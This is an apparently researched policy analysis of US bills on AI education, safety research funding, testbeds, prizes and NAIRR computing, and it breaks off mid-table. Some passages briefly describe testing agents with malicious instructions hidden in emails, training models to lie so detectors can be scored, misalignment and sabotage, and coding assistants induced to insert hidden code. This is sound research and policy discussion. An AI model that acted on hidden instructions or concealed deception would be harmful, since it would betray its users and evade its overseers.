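The new bill has far fewer listed supporters than the 2024 bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists 12 organisations that endorsed the 2024 bill, including OpenAI, Google, IBM, the Center for AI Policy (a group that campaigned for AI safety laws), the Institute for Progress and two professional societies for psychologists and human factors specialists. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists only IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, and SeedAI, a nonprofit, as supporters of the new bill. SeedAI is the only organisation on both lists.

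The others may not have changed their minds, since the committee's lists can be incomplete. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act of 2025* lists three endorsers for that bill, while the office of its sponsor, Rep. Fong, lists 14, including OpenAI. Still, a sponsor would normally want to advertise a large AI company's support, so the absence of OpenAI, Google and IBM from the new list is some evidence that they have not yet endorsed H.R. 9334.

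### The NSF AI Education Act

Vince Fong, a California Republican, and Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, lead H.R. 5351, a much broader bill about teaching people, from school pupils to professors, to build and use AI. The committee replaced the bill's text in June, as it did with H.R. 9334.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026) would let NSF support undergraduates and graduate students for up to five years. The money could cover tuition, fees, a stipend and professional development. To qualify, students would have to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents and enroll at a community college or university in a course of study related to the "design, research, assessment, development, deployment, integration, or application" of AI.

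The substitute doesn't contain the words "safety" or "trustworthy". A student of AI safety could still benefit, since a computer science degree would almost certainly qualify and the bill doesn't restrict what a doctoral student researches. The word "assessment" even fits testing models for dangerous behaviour. The five years of support would be more useful to a doctoral student than the three years under H.R. 9334. But students who want to make AI models more powerful would be equally eligible, and there are likely to be many more of them.

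A second type of award would pay for up to one year of professional development. Students and faculty could work with companies to gain AI skills, and school staff could learn to use AI in the classroom. A safety researcher might use such an award to spend time at an AI company. The bill's research grants, however, cover only AI in schools: how to teach it, how to train teachers and how it affects learning. The wider AI package from Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, mentioned below, has a section with a similar title.

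At the markup, the House Science Committee added workshops on gaps in the evidence about how classroom AI affects children, according to its record of the meeting. These workshops are the closest the bill comes to studying harm from AI, but they are about children's education and welfare, so they would not help develop ways of controlling AI systems.

NSF would also have to report to Congress on the scholarships within seven years. The report could include the number of students, the share who finish their studies and the share who find work in a related field. It would not have to include which areas of AI the students studied, so Congress might not learn how many went into safety.

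Unlike H.R. 9334, H.R. 5351 authorizes a specific amount, $1,055,060,000 a year for 2027 to 2031, or about $5.3 billion in all. The money is for everything NSF does under section 5401, including AI research, not just scholarships. The annual amount is the same as the section authorized for 2025. NSF reported $965 million in AI funding in 2025, so even the full amount would leave little room for large new scholarships unless NSF cut other AI work.

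If both bills became law, the fellowships in H.R. 9334 would fall under the same authorization because they would be in the same section, but they would not be guaranteed a share of it. Congress would also have to reconcile the texts, since both bills insert a new subparagraph (D) in the same place.

### The Senate's version

The Senate has a different bill with almost the same name, the *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (S. 3957). Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it in March 2026. It would fund scholarships for up to four years for undergraduates and up to three for graduate students.

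The Senate bill is more specific about what students should study, with separate scholarships for AI in agriculture, education and advanced manufacturing. A further category covers the "development, deployment, integration, or application" of AI, as well as quantum hybrid computing, which combines quantum and ordinary computers. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek bigger NSF role in AI education* describes a similar emphasis on manufacturing, agriculture and education in the original House bill, but the substitute dropped it.

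The Senate bill doesn't mention safety either, and its wording is slightly less favourable to students who want to study it. Its general AI category omits "research" and "assessment", two words in the House bill that would help these students argue that they qualify. A student who wanted to develop safer models could probably still get a scholarship, but one who only wanted to find faults in existing models would need "development" to be read broadly.

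The bill has a section for quantum students, with fellowships, scholarships and temporary jobs at agencies, national laboratories and companies. The senators were evidently willing to steer students towards particular fields, but they didn't include a similar section for AI safety, which would have taken up about a page.

Much of the rest of the bill concerns basic training in AI. One-year fellowships would teach professionals skills such as "prompt engineering", or writing good instructions for an AI model. The bill would also set up prize competitions for ways to train at least a million workers by 2030. Like H.R. 9334, it would have NIST describe AI jobs, including supporting roles in ethics, privacy and law. NIST would have to publish these descriptions "not less than 540 days" after the bill became law, a drafting slip that sets an earliest date where the senators presumably wanted a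 deadline.

The Senate and House versions of the scholarships may differ little in practice. NSF "shall award" them under the Senate bill and "may" under the House bill, but section 15 of the Senate bill makes them compulsory only if Congress or someone else provides enough money.

### Money for colleges with less AI research

The committee voted down two proposed additions to H.R. 5351. One, from Salinas, who co-wrote the bill, would have created up to eight centres of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. The original bill included eight, and the Senate bill still provides for at least five. The centres would mostly spread good teaching practice and help students find jobs, so leaving them out makes little difference to safety research.

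The other rejected amendment, from Foushee, would have written NSF's ExpandAI programme into law. ExpandAI helps universities and colleges that do little AI research to do more. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) describes the programme's aim as expanding capacity and broadening participation in AI research and education.

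Foushee has also proposed this as a separate bill, the Expanding AI Voices Act, with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican. It would favour institutions outside the top 100 for federal research spending, as well as those that serve many minority students, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill seeks to boost NSF program to expand AI access*. They could use the money to hire AI faculty, build up research, prepare students for graduate school and teach the ethical and responsible use of AI. FedScoop's list of uses doesn't include safety research.

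A bill like this could help safety research indirectly. A college hiring its first few AI professors might choose one who works on robustness, and that professor could then take on students with fellowships under H.R. 9334. But nothing would encourage the college to choose that professor over someone who applies AI to farming.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) may revive both rejected ideas. This large House package from Lieu, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, has sections on community college centres and on "expanding capacity in artificial intelligence science". It also has a section on AI scholarships and fellowships.

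The table compares the main awards in these bills. "Allowed" means the text names safety or a broader subject that includes it, such as trustworthy AI or AI risks. "Absent" means the text names neither, though some recipients might still study safety. None of the awards requires recipients to study safety.

| Award | Who is paid | For what | For how long | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9334: fellowships | Graduate students and postdocs | Research on trustworthy AI | Up to 3 years | Allowed |
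| H.R. 9334: skills training | Students and postdocs in any science | Learning to use AI in their research | No set length | Absent |
| H.R. 9334: NIST testing awards | Universities and nonprofits | Measuring AI risks | No set length | Allowed |
| H.R. 5351: scholarships and fellowships | Undergraduates and graduate students | Study related to AI | Up to 5 years | Absent |
| H.R. 5351: professional development | Students, faculty and school staff | Gaining AI skills with companies | Up to 1 year | Absent |
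| S. 3957: undergraduate scholarships | Undergraduates | AI, quantum hybrid computing, or AI in farming, education or manufacturing | Up to 4 years | Absent |
| S. 3957: graduate scholarships | Graduate students | The same fields | Up to 3 years | Absent |
| Expanding AI Voices Act | Mainly institutions with less federal research money | Building up AI research and teaching | Awards to institutions | Absent |

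## Which bills would pay for the research itself?

Four bills in the 119th Congress would support research on AI systems, with safety among the possible subjects. Only H.R. 6402 has AI safety research as its main purpose, and it provides no money. H.R. 9363 would organise research inside NIST, S. 3952 would set up shared test facilities, and S. 3809 would offer prizes. None of the four guarantees any university a grant for safety research. Two larger packages, H.R. 8516 and a draft called the Great American AI Act, address many of the same subjects. H.R. 8516 would also rewrite the Energy Department's AI research programme, which includes safety.

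### The SAFE AI Research Grants bill

Kevin Kiley of California introduced H.R. 6402 in December 2025. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), the National Academy of Sciences would set up a grant programme for "safe AI models and safe AI research". It would have to do three things:

1. Write guiding principles and ethical considerations for the grants, after consulting industry, government and academia and taking comments from the public.
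2. Send Congress a detailed proposal within a year of the bill becoming law, with a budget for running the programme and a request for money based on the number of grants.
3. Set up the programme, using the principles as a guide.

The proposal would have to identify the areas of "safe AI" that need more research. It would also have to explain how the Academy would invite applications, evaluate grant recipients and check whether they achieved what they promised. The last requirement is a good one because it would help Congress judge whether the grants were worth continuing.

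The bill provides no money for any of this, so Congress would have to act again. If the bill became law in mid-2027, for example, the proposal would be due in mid-2028, when Congress would be well into its work on the fiscal year 2029 budget. The money might then arrive in late 2029, and the Academy would still have to choose the projects, so the first grants could come more than two years after the bill passed.

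The bill also does not define "safe AI". Its closest wording is that AI development should ensure "security, reliability, and consonance with human values". The last phrase resembles what researchers call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The deception tests described earlier and a project to stop a chatbot from giving rude answers would both easily fit this wording, so the Academy would have to decide how much money to give each.

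The wording on who could apply is just as open. The grants are for safe models as well as safety research, and the bill doesn't restrict them to universities or nonprofits. A company could therefore ask for money to make its own product safer. That might be worth funding in some cases, but it would leave less money for research that every developer can use.

### Can the National Academy of Sciences run it?

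The National Academy of Sciences is a private, nonprofit society of scientists that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. It mostly produces reports, but it can run a grant programme. Its Gulf Research Program, for example, began with $500 million from the criminal settlements over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and makes grants to outside researchers.

The bill assigns every task to the Academy's "Director", but the Academy's head is called the president. Congress could correct this by changing one word, and the mistake is unlikely to confuse anyone in the meantime.

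A bigger problem is that the bill doesn't involve a federal agency. When Congress wants a study from the Academy, it usually tells an agency to arrange one, and the agency pays for it under a contract. H.R. 6402 directly instructs the Academy instead. No agency would have to pay for the year of planning, let alone the grants, and it is unclear what would happen if the Academy declined to do the work for free.

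NSF seems a better choice than the Academy for a small programme that needs to start quickly. It already has the staff, reviewers and software to handle tens of thousands of proposals a year, and it has run an AI safety programme before. There is still a reasonable case for the Academy. It has access to many of the country's best scientists, and a private body might be better protected from political appointees who want to approve individual grants.

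Kiley had proposed a nearly identical bill in October 2023. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2023), had one cosponsor, Texas Democrat Sylvia Garcia, and expired with the 118th Congress. The new version repeats its findings, its one-year deadline and its mistake about the Director. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, lists no cosponsors for the new version and no action since its introduction.

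### The AI Security and Innovation Act

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has much more support. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four cosponsors, including Valerie Foushee and Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The bill would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

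The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains one clear research duty. The centre "shall carry out a program of measurement research" on what AI systems can and can't do, and track how this changes over time. It would also have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and rival countries, and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary testing standards. These could cover robustness, interpretability, and the security of data centres and computer hardware.

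This research would help people who work on AI safety. Researchers testing a model for dangerous abilities, for instance, need a method that other teams can repeat with similar results, and NIST specialises in that kind of problem. The centre could also sign voluntary agreements with AI companies to evaluate their systems, including in classified settings. Few university groups could get such access on their own.

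Almost all of the work, however, would take place inside the government. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the centre but creates no grants for universities. The centre would have to "seek to consult" outside groups, including academics, small businesses and nonprofits. Its yearly report to Congress would have to cover any shortage of skilled staff and could recommend fellowships or temporary posts for outside experts. The bill doesn't bar the centre from paying a university for a study, but with $20 million to cover all its other duties, the centre might have little to spare.

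Universities might not see the results either. The centre could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and it could release information from a company only with that company's consent. Companies would probably share less without that protection. But a professor who wanted to check the centre's conclusions, or find out why a model failed a test, might not have the information to do so.

The committee put the power to pay outside researchers in H.R. 9334 rather than H.R. 9363. At the same markup, it passed Foushee's amendment to H.R. 9334, which would let NIST fund independent testing by universities and nonprofits. If Congress passed only H.R. 9363, universities would not get that money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee also put off possible changes to the centre's funding.

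### Interpretability, misalignment and the word "safety"

Foushee also offered an amendment to H.R. 9363 on interpretability, which the committee adopted by voice vote. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives adds a phrase to the centre's duty to support standards for testing AI systems, so that the standards can cover testing "to advance the explainability and interpretability" of those systems. The bill already mentioned interpretability in the next clause. The House Science Committee summarises the amendment as "Includes explainability and interpretability research", but it doesn't fund any research.

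The amendment could still help a little. Interpretability researchers often disagree about whether a method has explained a model's behaviour or only produced a plausible story, and a good standard for judging explanations would make methods easier to compare. But the amendment would not pay universities to develop those methods.

Another of Foushee's amendments, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the seven threats that the substitute lists for the centre to work on. The seven include tampering with a model, extracting a copy of it, and "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. In all seven, the danger comes mainly from people who attack or misuse an AI system. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, so the amendment would have brought the bill closer to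 AI safety in the narrow sense. The amendment doesn't define sabotage, which could mean a model that secretly does its work badly or a person who damages a model.

Foushee withdrew this amendment, so the committee didn't vote on it. The withdrawal is weak evidence about what members think of misalignment, because most of the amendment was about protecting children and the committee's summary mentions only child safety. The centre could probably study misalignment anyway, since the bill lets it look at any "flaw" in an AI system that could affect security. But the bill wouldn't specifically require it to, and the substitute doesn't use the word "safety".

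Two other amendments did add subjects that matter for safety. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added the development of standards for AI agents. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, a subject close to one of the challenges in the second cycle of AI Forge. The university teams in that programme could use the centre's assessments to learn which abilities to prepare for, but the amendment would not fund the teams.

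The committee approved three smaller NIST bills at the same markup that could support safety research indirectly:

- H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a national database. Researchers could use it to check whether the failures they study in the laboratory also happen in real use.
- H.R. 6461 would have NIST develop templates for documenting AI models, which might tell outside researchers more about how a company built and tested a model.
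- H.R. 8893 would have NIST support research on detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin. This is the only one of the three with research as a main purpose, but its subject is fake media and not the behaviour of AI systems.

### Shared test facilities in S. 3952

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in February 2026 with Maria Cantwell and two other senators. Like H.R. 9363, it would write CAISI into law. It would also require NIST and the Energy Department, working with NSF, to start a testbed programme within a year.

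A testbed is a physical or computer environment where people can run repeatable tests of a technology under controlled conditions. For an AI agent, it might be an imitation of a company's network, with fake email accounts and customer records. Researchers could give the agent a job there, hide a malicious instruction in one of the emails, and record what it does. If the agent leaks the records, no real customer is harmed. Another team could then run the same test on a different agent and compare the results.

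The programme would bring together national laboratories, NIST, the NAIRR pilot, companies and other public and private bodies. It could support research and development as well as testing. Companies could volunteer their large AI models, and products built on them, for evaluation.

Some of the bill's requirements would especially help universities. NIST and the Energy Department would have to study how to reduce the computing power that tests require. Where practicable, they would also have to design tests for high, medium and low amounts of computing power. A version of a good test that needs little computing power would let a small university group study a problem it could not otherwise afford to. Companies have less reason to develop such tests because they already have the computers.

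However, the bill doesn't require NIST or the Energy Department to give a university a grant, or even a place in the programme. It only requires them to consult academia "as appropriate". They could also use an existing programme, so modestly expanding current work might be enough to comply. The bill doesn't specify an amount of funding for the testbeds. The Energy Department would normally have to be reimbursed for any computing time or expertise it provided to the other agencies.

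The priorities are also narrower than AI safety. The programme must first look for security vulnerabilities, with special attention to cyberattacks by AI and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Some of this work would be classified, and most graduate students couldn't take part in it or publish the results. The list doesn't include models that deceive their users, though the agencies could choose to add them under "other capabilities".

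Outside researchers would face a further obstacle, because only NIST and the company could see confidential material that a company gave the programme. A university that helped to run a test might therefore lack the details it needed to explain the result. NIST could share combined, anonymous data, but this would be of little use to interpretability researchers, who need access to the inside of a particular model.

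The bill also sets odd standards for evaluating the programme. After three years, the agencies would have to report how well it encouraged collaboration and how it affected the "integration and use" of AI. If a testbed revealed a serious fault in a product and hospitals stopped using it, that would count against the programme on the second measure. The number of faults found, or the share that developers fixed, would be better measures for safety.

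### Prizes for solving AI problems

Another section of S. 3952 could pay for safety research through prizes. It would let the White House science office and an interagency committee set up "grand challenges", which are contests to solve difficult, clearly defined problems. The bill lists 14 suggested priorities for these contests, and several fit technical safety research quite well. One is "mechanistic interpretability", which would include the interpretability project described earlier. Another covers control, robustness and "steerability", or how reliably people can direct an AI system.

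But the list of priorities is only a suggestion. It also includes improving ship engines, detecting smuggled fentanyl and modelling a single cell. The White House could choose those and leave out interpretability, or hold no contests.

Unlike an ordinary prize bill, the section would also let the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and NSF make "other research and development investments" in the chosen priorities, subject to funding. NSF could presumably use this to give a university a normal grant for interpretability. Each investment would have to benefit US industry and make the US economy more competitive. A professor could argue that the research qualifies because businesses will buy more AI if they can trust it, but that argument would be harder to make for a study that found reasons to delay a product.

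The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3809, deals only with prizes and public data. Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich sponsor it in the Senate, and Ted Lieu and Obernolte lead the House version, H.R. 7434. The bill would require NSF to start a prize programme within a year. NSF could hold contests in any of 16 categories, which range from agriculture to space. The last category combines robustness, interpretability and safety with privacy, bias and other problems that affect AI in many fields.

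The only contest the bill would require NSF to hold is on using AI against cancer, and each winner would receive at least $10 million. Winners of other contests would receive at least $1 million each. NSF could hold the cancer contest and several more on energy or farming without offering a prize for safety. The Office of Senator Cory Booker's summary of the bill, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), lists bias, content provenance and explainability as examples of problems with AI itself, but not safety.

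H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, contains its own version of the Grand Challenges bill. The three sets of prize provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | S. 3809 | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the government hold contests? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where safety appears | In one of 16 categories | In several of 14 suggested priorities | In one of 16 categories |
| Required subject | Cancer | None | Cancer |
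| Smallest cash prize | $1 million | Not set | $1 million |
| Can it also fund other research? | No | Yes | No |

### Would a safety prize work?

NSF would have to publish a specific problem, a way to measure success and a way to check the results. Some safety problems suit this format. For example, NSF could train 20 language models, secretly train half of them to lie about one subject, and pay the team that best identified those models. The judges would know the right answers because they had done the training.

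The winning method might still fail outside the contest. A habit planted on purpose could be easier to find than one that develops by accident during training. Contestants might also learn to spot signs of the planting instead of signs of lying. NSF could reduce this problem by planting habits in several different ways and keeping some of them secret until the end. A fair contest would be much harder to design for a goal such as "understand how this model makes decisions", because researchers don't agree on what would count as success.

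Prizes are also a poor way to support students. A grant pays people while they work, but a team competing for a prize has to cover its own costs first and may never recover them. A large AI company can bear that risk more easily than a university. S. 3809 would allow contests with several stages, and smaller prizes along the way would help, but the bill's $1 million minimum for each winner may make those smaller prizes difficult to offer.

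The nationality rules could also cause problems. Individual winners must be US citizens or permanent residents, even if they compete in a group. A university might be able to enter as an institution, but a foreign doctoral student who did much of the work might not be able to share the prize. This matters in computer science, where many doctoral students come from abroad.

The best argument for S. 3809 is that a safety prize might not need an appropriation. NSF could accept money from companies, nonprofits and other government bodies, as long as it ignored their support when choosing winners. Open Philanthropy contributed to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and a similar donor could pay for a prize on deception or control. Federal agencies already have a general power to hold prize contests under an older law that the bill cites repeatedly. NSF may therefore not need S. 3809 to accept such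 an offer, although a law requiring it to run prizes would make it more likely to accept.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

Lieu and Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516 on 27 April 2026. The bill combines more than 20 proposals, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). It follows up on the report of an AI task force that they led in the previous Congress. Besides provisions on prizes, computing and education, the bill has two that could pay for safety research.

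The first concerns CAISI, which the U.S. House of Representatives text would require to "support research that assesses and mitigates" risks to the reliability, security and safety of AI systems "across several timescales". This is a better basis for safety research than anything in H.R. 9363 because it covers reducing risks as well as measuring them, and the reference to several timescales would allow work on systems that don't exist yet. "Support" could include grants to universities, though the bill doesn't specify this. It authorizes only $10 million for the centre, for a single year.

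Obernolte sponsored both this package and H.R. 9363, which he introduced less than two months later. The package's CAISI section lists safety among the centre's main concerns and repeats the word throughout. The June substitute uses "security" and "reliability" instead. Some work, such as testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, would be the same under either wording. But a study of whether a model hides its own mistakes fits much better under "safety", and H.R. 9363 is the bill the committee has approved.

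The second provision would rewrite the Energy Department's AI research programme. Under it, the department "shall award financial assistance" for research on topics that include eight listed areas, one of which is trustworthy AI, including explainability, bias, safety and robustness. The department already makes grants to universities, so this is probably the most direct way either package would fund safety research at universities.

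However, the wording on safety is the same as in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so the package would mostly continue an existing policy. Most of the other topics on the list are about using AI for simulations, energy and national security, or building better computers for AI, and they are closer to the department's usual work. The list sets no share for any topic, so the department could meet the requirement with a few safety projects a year.

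Other parts of the programme may be more valuable. The department would have to set up research efforts across its offices "to understand and mitigate" AI risks. It would also have to support at least two AI research institutes, chosen through merit review. The bill doesn't require any of the institutes to focus on safety, but if one did, a group of universities could have stable funding for five years, long enough to train several doctoral students.

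By contrast, the package is specific about research on using AI in medicine. The National Institutes of Health would have to create grants for studying generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The listed subjects include taking notes for doctors, speeding up insurance claims and improving customer service. Applicants who encourage hospitals and clinics to adopt AI would get priority. How often these systems give dangerous advice is not a listed subject, though a university could propose to study it under a general clause about improving health care.

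### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte's larger draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), began circulating for discussion in June 2026. One of its titles covers testbeds, public data and federal grand challenges under headings similar to those in S. 3952, so the draft seems to bring the Senate's approach into a House package more than it adds a new way to fund safety research.

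It also has many sections on how AI affects work, including ones on better labour market data, support for evaluating automation, and a forecasting prize. Such research would help the government prepare for job losses, but it would not make AI systems safer.

The biggest change for safety would probably be at CAISI, which would have a budget of $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre could then afford to commission research from universities as well as do its own. The draft would also require the government's cybersecurity agency to give grants to developers of important open-source software, which could make some of the software that AI systems depend on more secure.

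The draft containing these provisions would also override state AI laws, which is much more controversial. Civil society organisations, labour groups and AI safety advocates have criticised the draft for this reason, so some of the people most likely to want public money for safety research oppose the package that contains it. They could instead support S. 3952, which also includes testbeds and interpretability prizes but would not override state laws.

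## Would a national computing resource let universities do this research?

A national computing resource would help with some of this research. A grant can pay a doctoral student, but some safety experiments also need computers that few universities own, or access to models that companies keep private. The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385 in the House, S. 4441 in the Senate) would write the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. That could ease the shortage of computers, but it would do little to give researchers access to private models, and neither version of the bill reserves computing time for safety research.

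### Which safety research needs large computers?

Much safety research needs very little computing. A team can run the deception tests described earlier by paying a company for online access to its model. Theoretical work and surveys of users cost even less, and many interpretability projects use small models that run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI.

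Researchers need more chips when they want to work inside a large model. A model with 70 billion numbers takes about 140 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per number. An H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes, so a team needs at least two to load the model and usually more to experiment on it. A model with a trillion numbers would need at least 25. Researchers can compress a model to save memory, but this may change how it behaves. One early NAIRR project, at the University of Utah, set out to test how compression affects a language model's accuracy, robustness and bias.

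Training is usually the most expensive part. To find out which tests catch a deceptive model, for example, a team might train dozens of versions, some with a deceptive habit and some without. Using small models would save money, but the team wouldn't know whether the results hold for large ones.

### Access to the inside of a model

More computing doesn't help if a company won't share its model. OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders send prompts to their best models but not download them. A researcher can read what such a model writes, but can't record or alter the activity inside it. University interpretability teams therefore mostly study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These are good enough for a lot of research, though findings about one company's open model may not apply to another company's closed one.

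The NAIRR pilot offers some access to closed models. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on "AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts", according to NSF's list of contributors. Anthropic offered 10 researchers access to its Claude model, but for projects on climate change. In both cases, researchers can see the model's answers but not its internals.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, may be more useful for interpretability. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, it uses a NAIRR supercomputer to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. A student at a small college could use it to run the interpretability project described earlier without owning a powerful machine, but only on models whose developers have released the weights.

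Both versions of the CREATE AI Act list "models" among the resources NAIRR would provide. Neither version requires companies to contribute models or to let researchers examine a model's internals.

### How far behind are universities?

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the machines available to the pilot in January 2026. Five federally supported systems had a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related chips. The pilot also offered several hundred older A100 chips and some specialised AI hardware.

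By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper by Pilz and colleagues, reported that a single supercomputer owned by the AI company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips in March of that year. That is nearly 150 times as many. The paper also estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The chip counts understate the gap, because NAIRR must share its machines with the rest of science, while a company can devote a whole supercomputer to one model.

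The pilot's capacity has been unstable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the initial machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Almost 88 per cent of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which the Energy Department planned to retire that October. The rest amounted to only about 600 H100s, so the newer machines have replaced just part of what Summit provided. By CSET's count, the total time AI projects had received on the pilot's machines would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

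Universities do not need as much computing as xAI for most safety research. Researchers seldom have to train a leading model from scratch, and studying a finished one takes much less computing. The gap in computing matters most for experiments on the training process itself, which universities can probably do only on a small scale.

### The pilot's record

NSF announced a new operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026 and said that the pilot had supported over 800 research projects since 2024. The two-year review, published some months earlier, reported more than 600 projects and 6,000 students across all states. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits have contributed to the pilot.

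The largest corporate pledges on NSF's list were $30 million from NVIDIA, including $24 million of cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised NSF a million hours on H100 chips. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, or xAI's supercomputer running for five hours.

Donations like these are useful but not dependable. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues marked the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause". A doctoral student whose experiments rely on a donated cloud could lose access halfway through, whereas the federal machines usually have a planned retirement date.

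NSF's totals don't show how many of the projects were about safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) listed AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis among the subjects of the first awards. Two of the five projects in NSF's two-year review are relevant, the Deep Inference Fabric and a University of Louisiana at Lafayette project that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The other three are about farm pests, cancer treatment and untying knots. NSF chose these five as showpieces, so they are poor evidence about the several hundred others. The pilot lists its awards online, so someone could classify them the way the Federation of American Scientists classified NSF's grants.

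Safety also seems to have become less central to the pilot. In 2024, CSET described it as intended particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* from an early round included fit with that call's theme among the criteria for choosing projects. By January 2026, only one of the pilot's six research focus areas mentioned interpretability, security and trust, and it also covered AI methods for scientific discovery. A proposal to design new materials with AI could therefore fit the same focus area as a proposal to detect deception.

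### How a researcher gets time

The application is much simpler than one for an NSF grant. According to Dahan and colleagues, a professor can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and at least two experts review it. They consider how well the project fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the project needs the computing requested. A committee with representatives from every provider then matches successful projects to machines. The professor should get a decision within three months and, if successful, has a year to use the computing time.

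Beginners can apply for a smaller start-up award, which lasts up to three months. Applications take about two weeks to review. Users must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. This is an advantage over the fellowships in H.R. 9334, which are closed to most foreign students.

Companies that provide computing sit on the matching committee, so they might see a safety researcher's proposal to look for faults in their own products. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to hide their proposals from the companies, but this rules out the donated resources, including OpenAI's safety credits.

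### What one award can buy

An early award gave NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, for research on AI vision models. At a commercial price of $2 an hour, a rough assumption, that time would cost $100,000. That is about two-thirds of what NSF's median research grant provides in a year, so few professors could pay for it out of a grant.

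Would this be enough for a major interpretability study? One of the largest published examples is *Gemma Scope* (2024), by Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained hundreds of "sparse autoencoders", small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns which people can try to interpret. The work used over a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3. The comparison goes as follows:

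1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth is about 6.3 × 10²².
2. An A100, the better of the two main chips in Delta, can do up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice, software might achieve 40 per cent of that.
3. At that rate, 50,000 hours gives about 2.2 × 10²² operations, or roughly a third of what *Gemma Scope* used.

A university team would therefore need about 140,000 GPU-hours to repeat the whole study. It would also need to plan for storage, because the Google team saved about 20 million gigabytes of data on the models' internal activity. But an ordinary award would easily cover work on one small model or a few layers of a larger one.

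Larger awards are possible. NVIDIA describes a team that built AI models of molecules with a 40-GPU cluster from NAIRR and 200,000 GPU-hours on an Energy Department machine. The project applied AI to science, but the same amount of computing would have been enough for a study on the scale of *Gemma Scope*. Google published the autoencoders from that study, so other researchers can use them without repeating the work. A few large awards for shared tools like these might do more for interpretability than many small ones.

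Testing takes far less computing than this. Suppose a team runs a deception test 10,000 times on an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the model reads and writes 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) each time. If a machine with eight GPUs handles 1,000 tokens a second, the experiment takes about 11 hours, or 89 GPU-hours. The award to NYU could cover more than 500 such experiments.

### What the CREATE AI Act would do

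Members of both parties first proposed the Act in July 2023, according to MeriTalk. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, lead the current House version, and the House Science Committee approved a substitute for it in June 2026. The four senators behind S. 4441 include Todd Young and Martin Heinrich. Roll Call reports that a broader AI bill that Obernolte is drafting with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also put NAIRR into law.

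Both versions would have NSF connect US researchers and teachers to computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational material. Agencies, states, companies and nonprofits could contribute. Researchers, teachers and students at universities and nonprofits would be eligible, along with some government staff and small businesses that have received federal money. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

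The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) differ in several ways:

| | House substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
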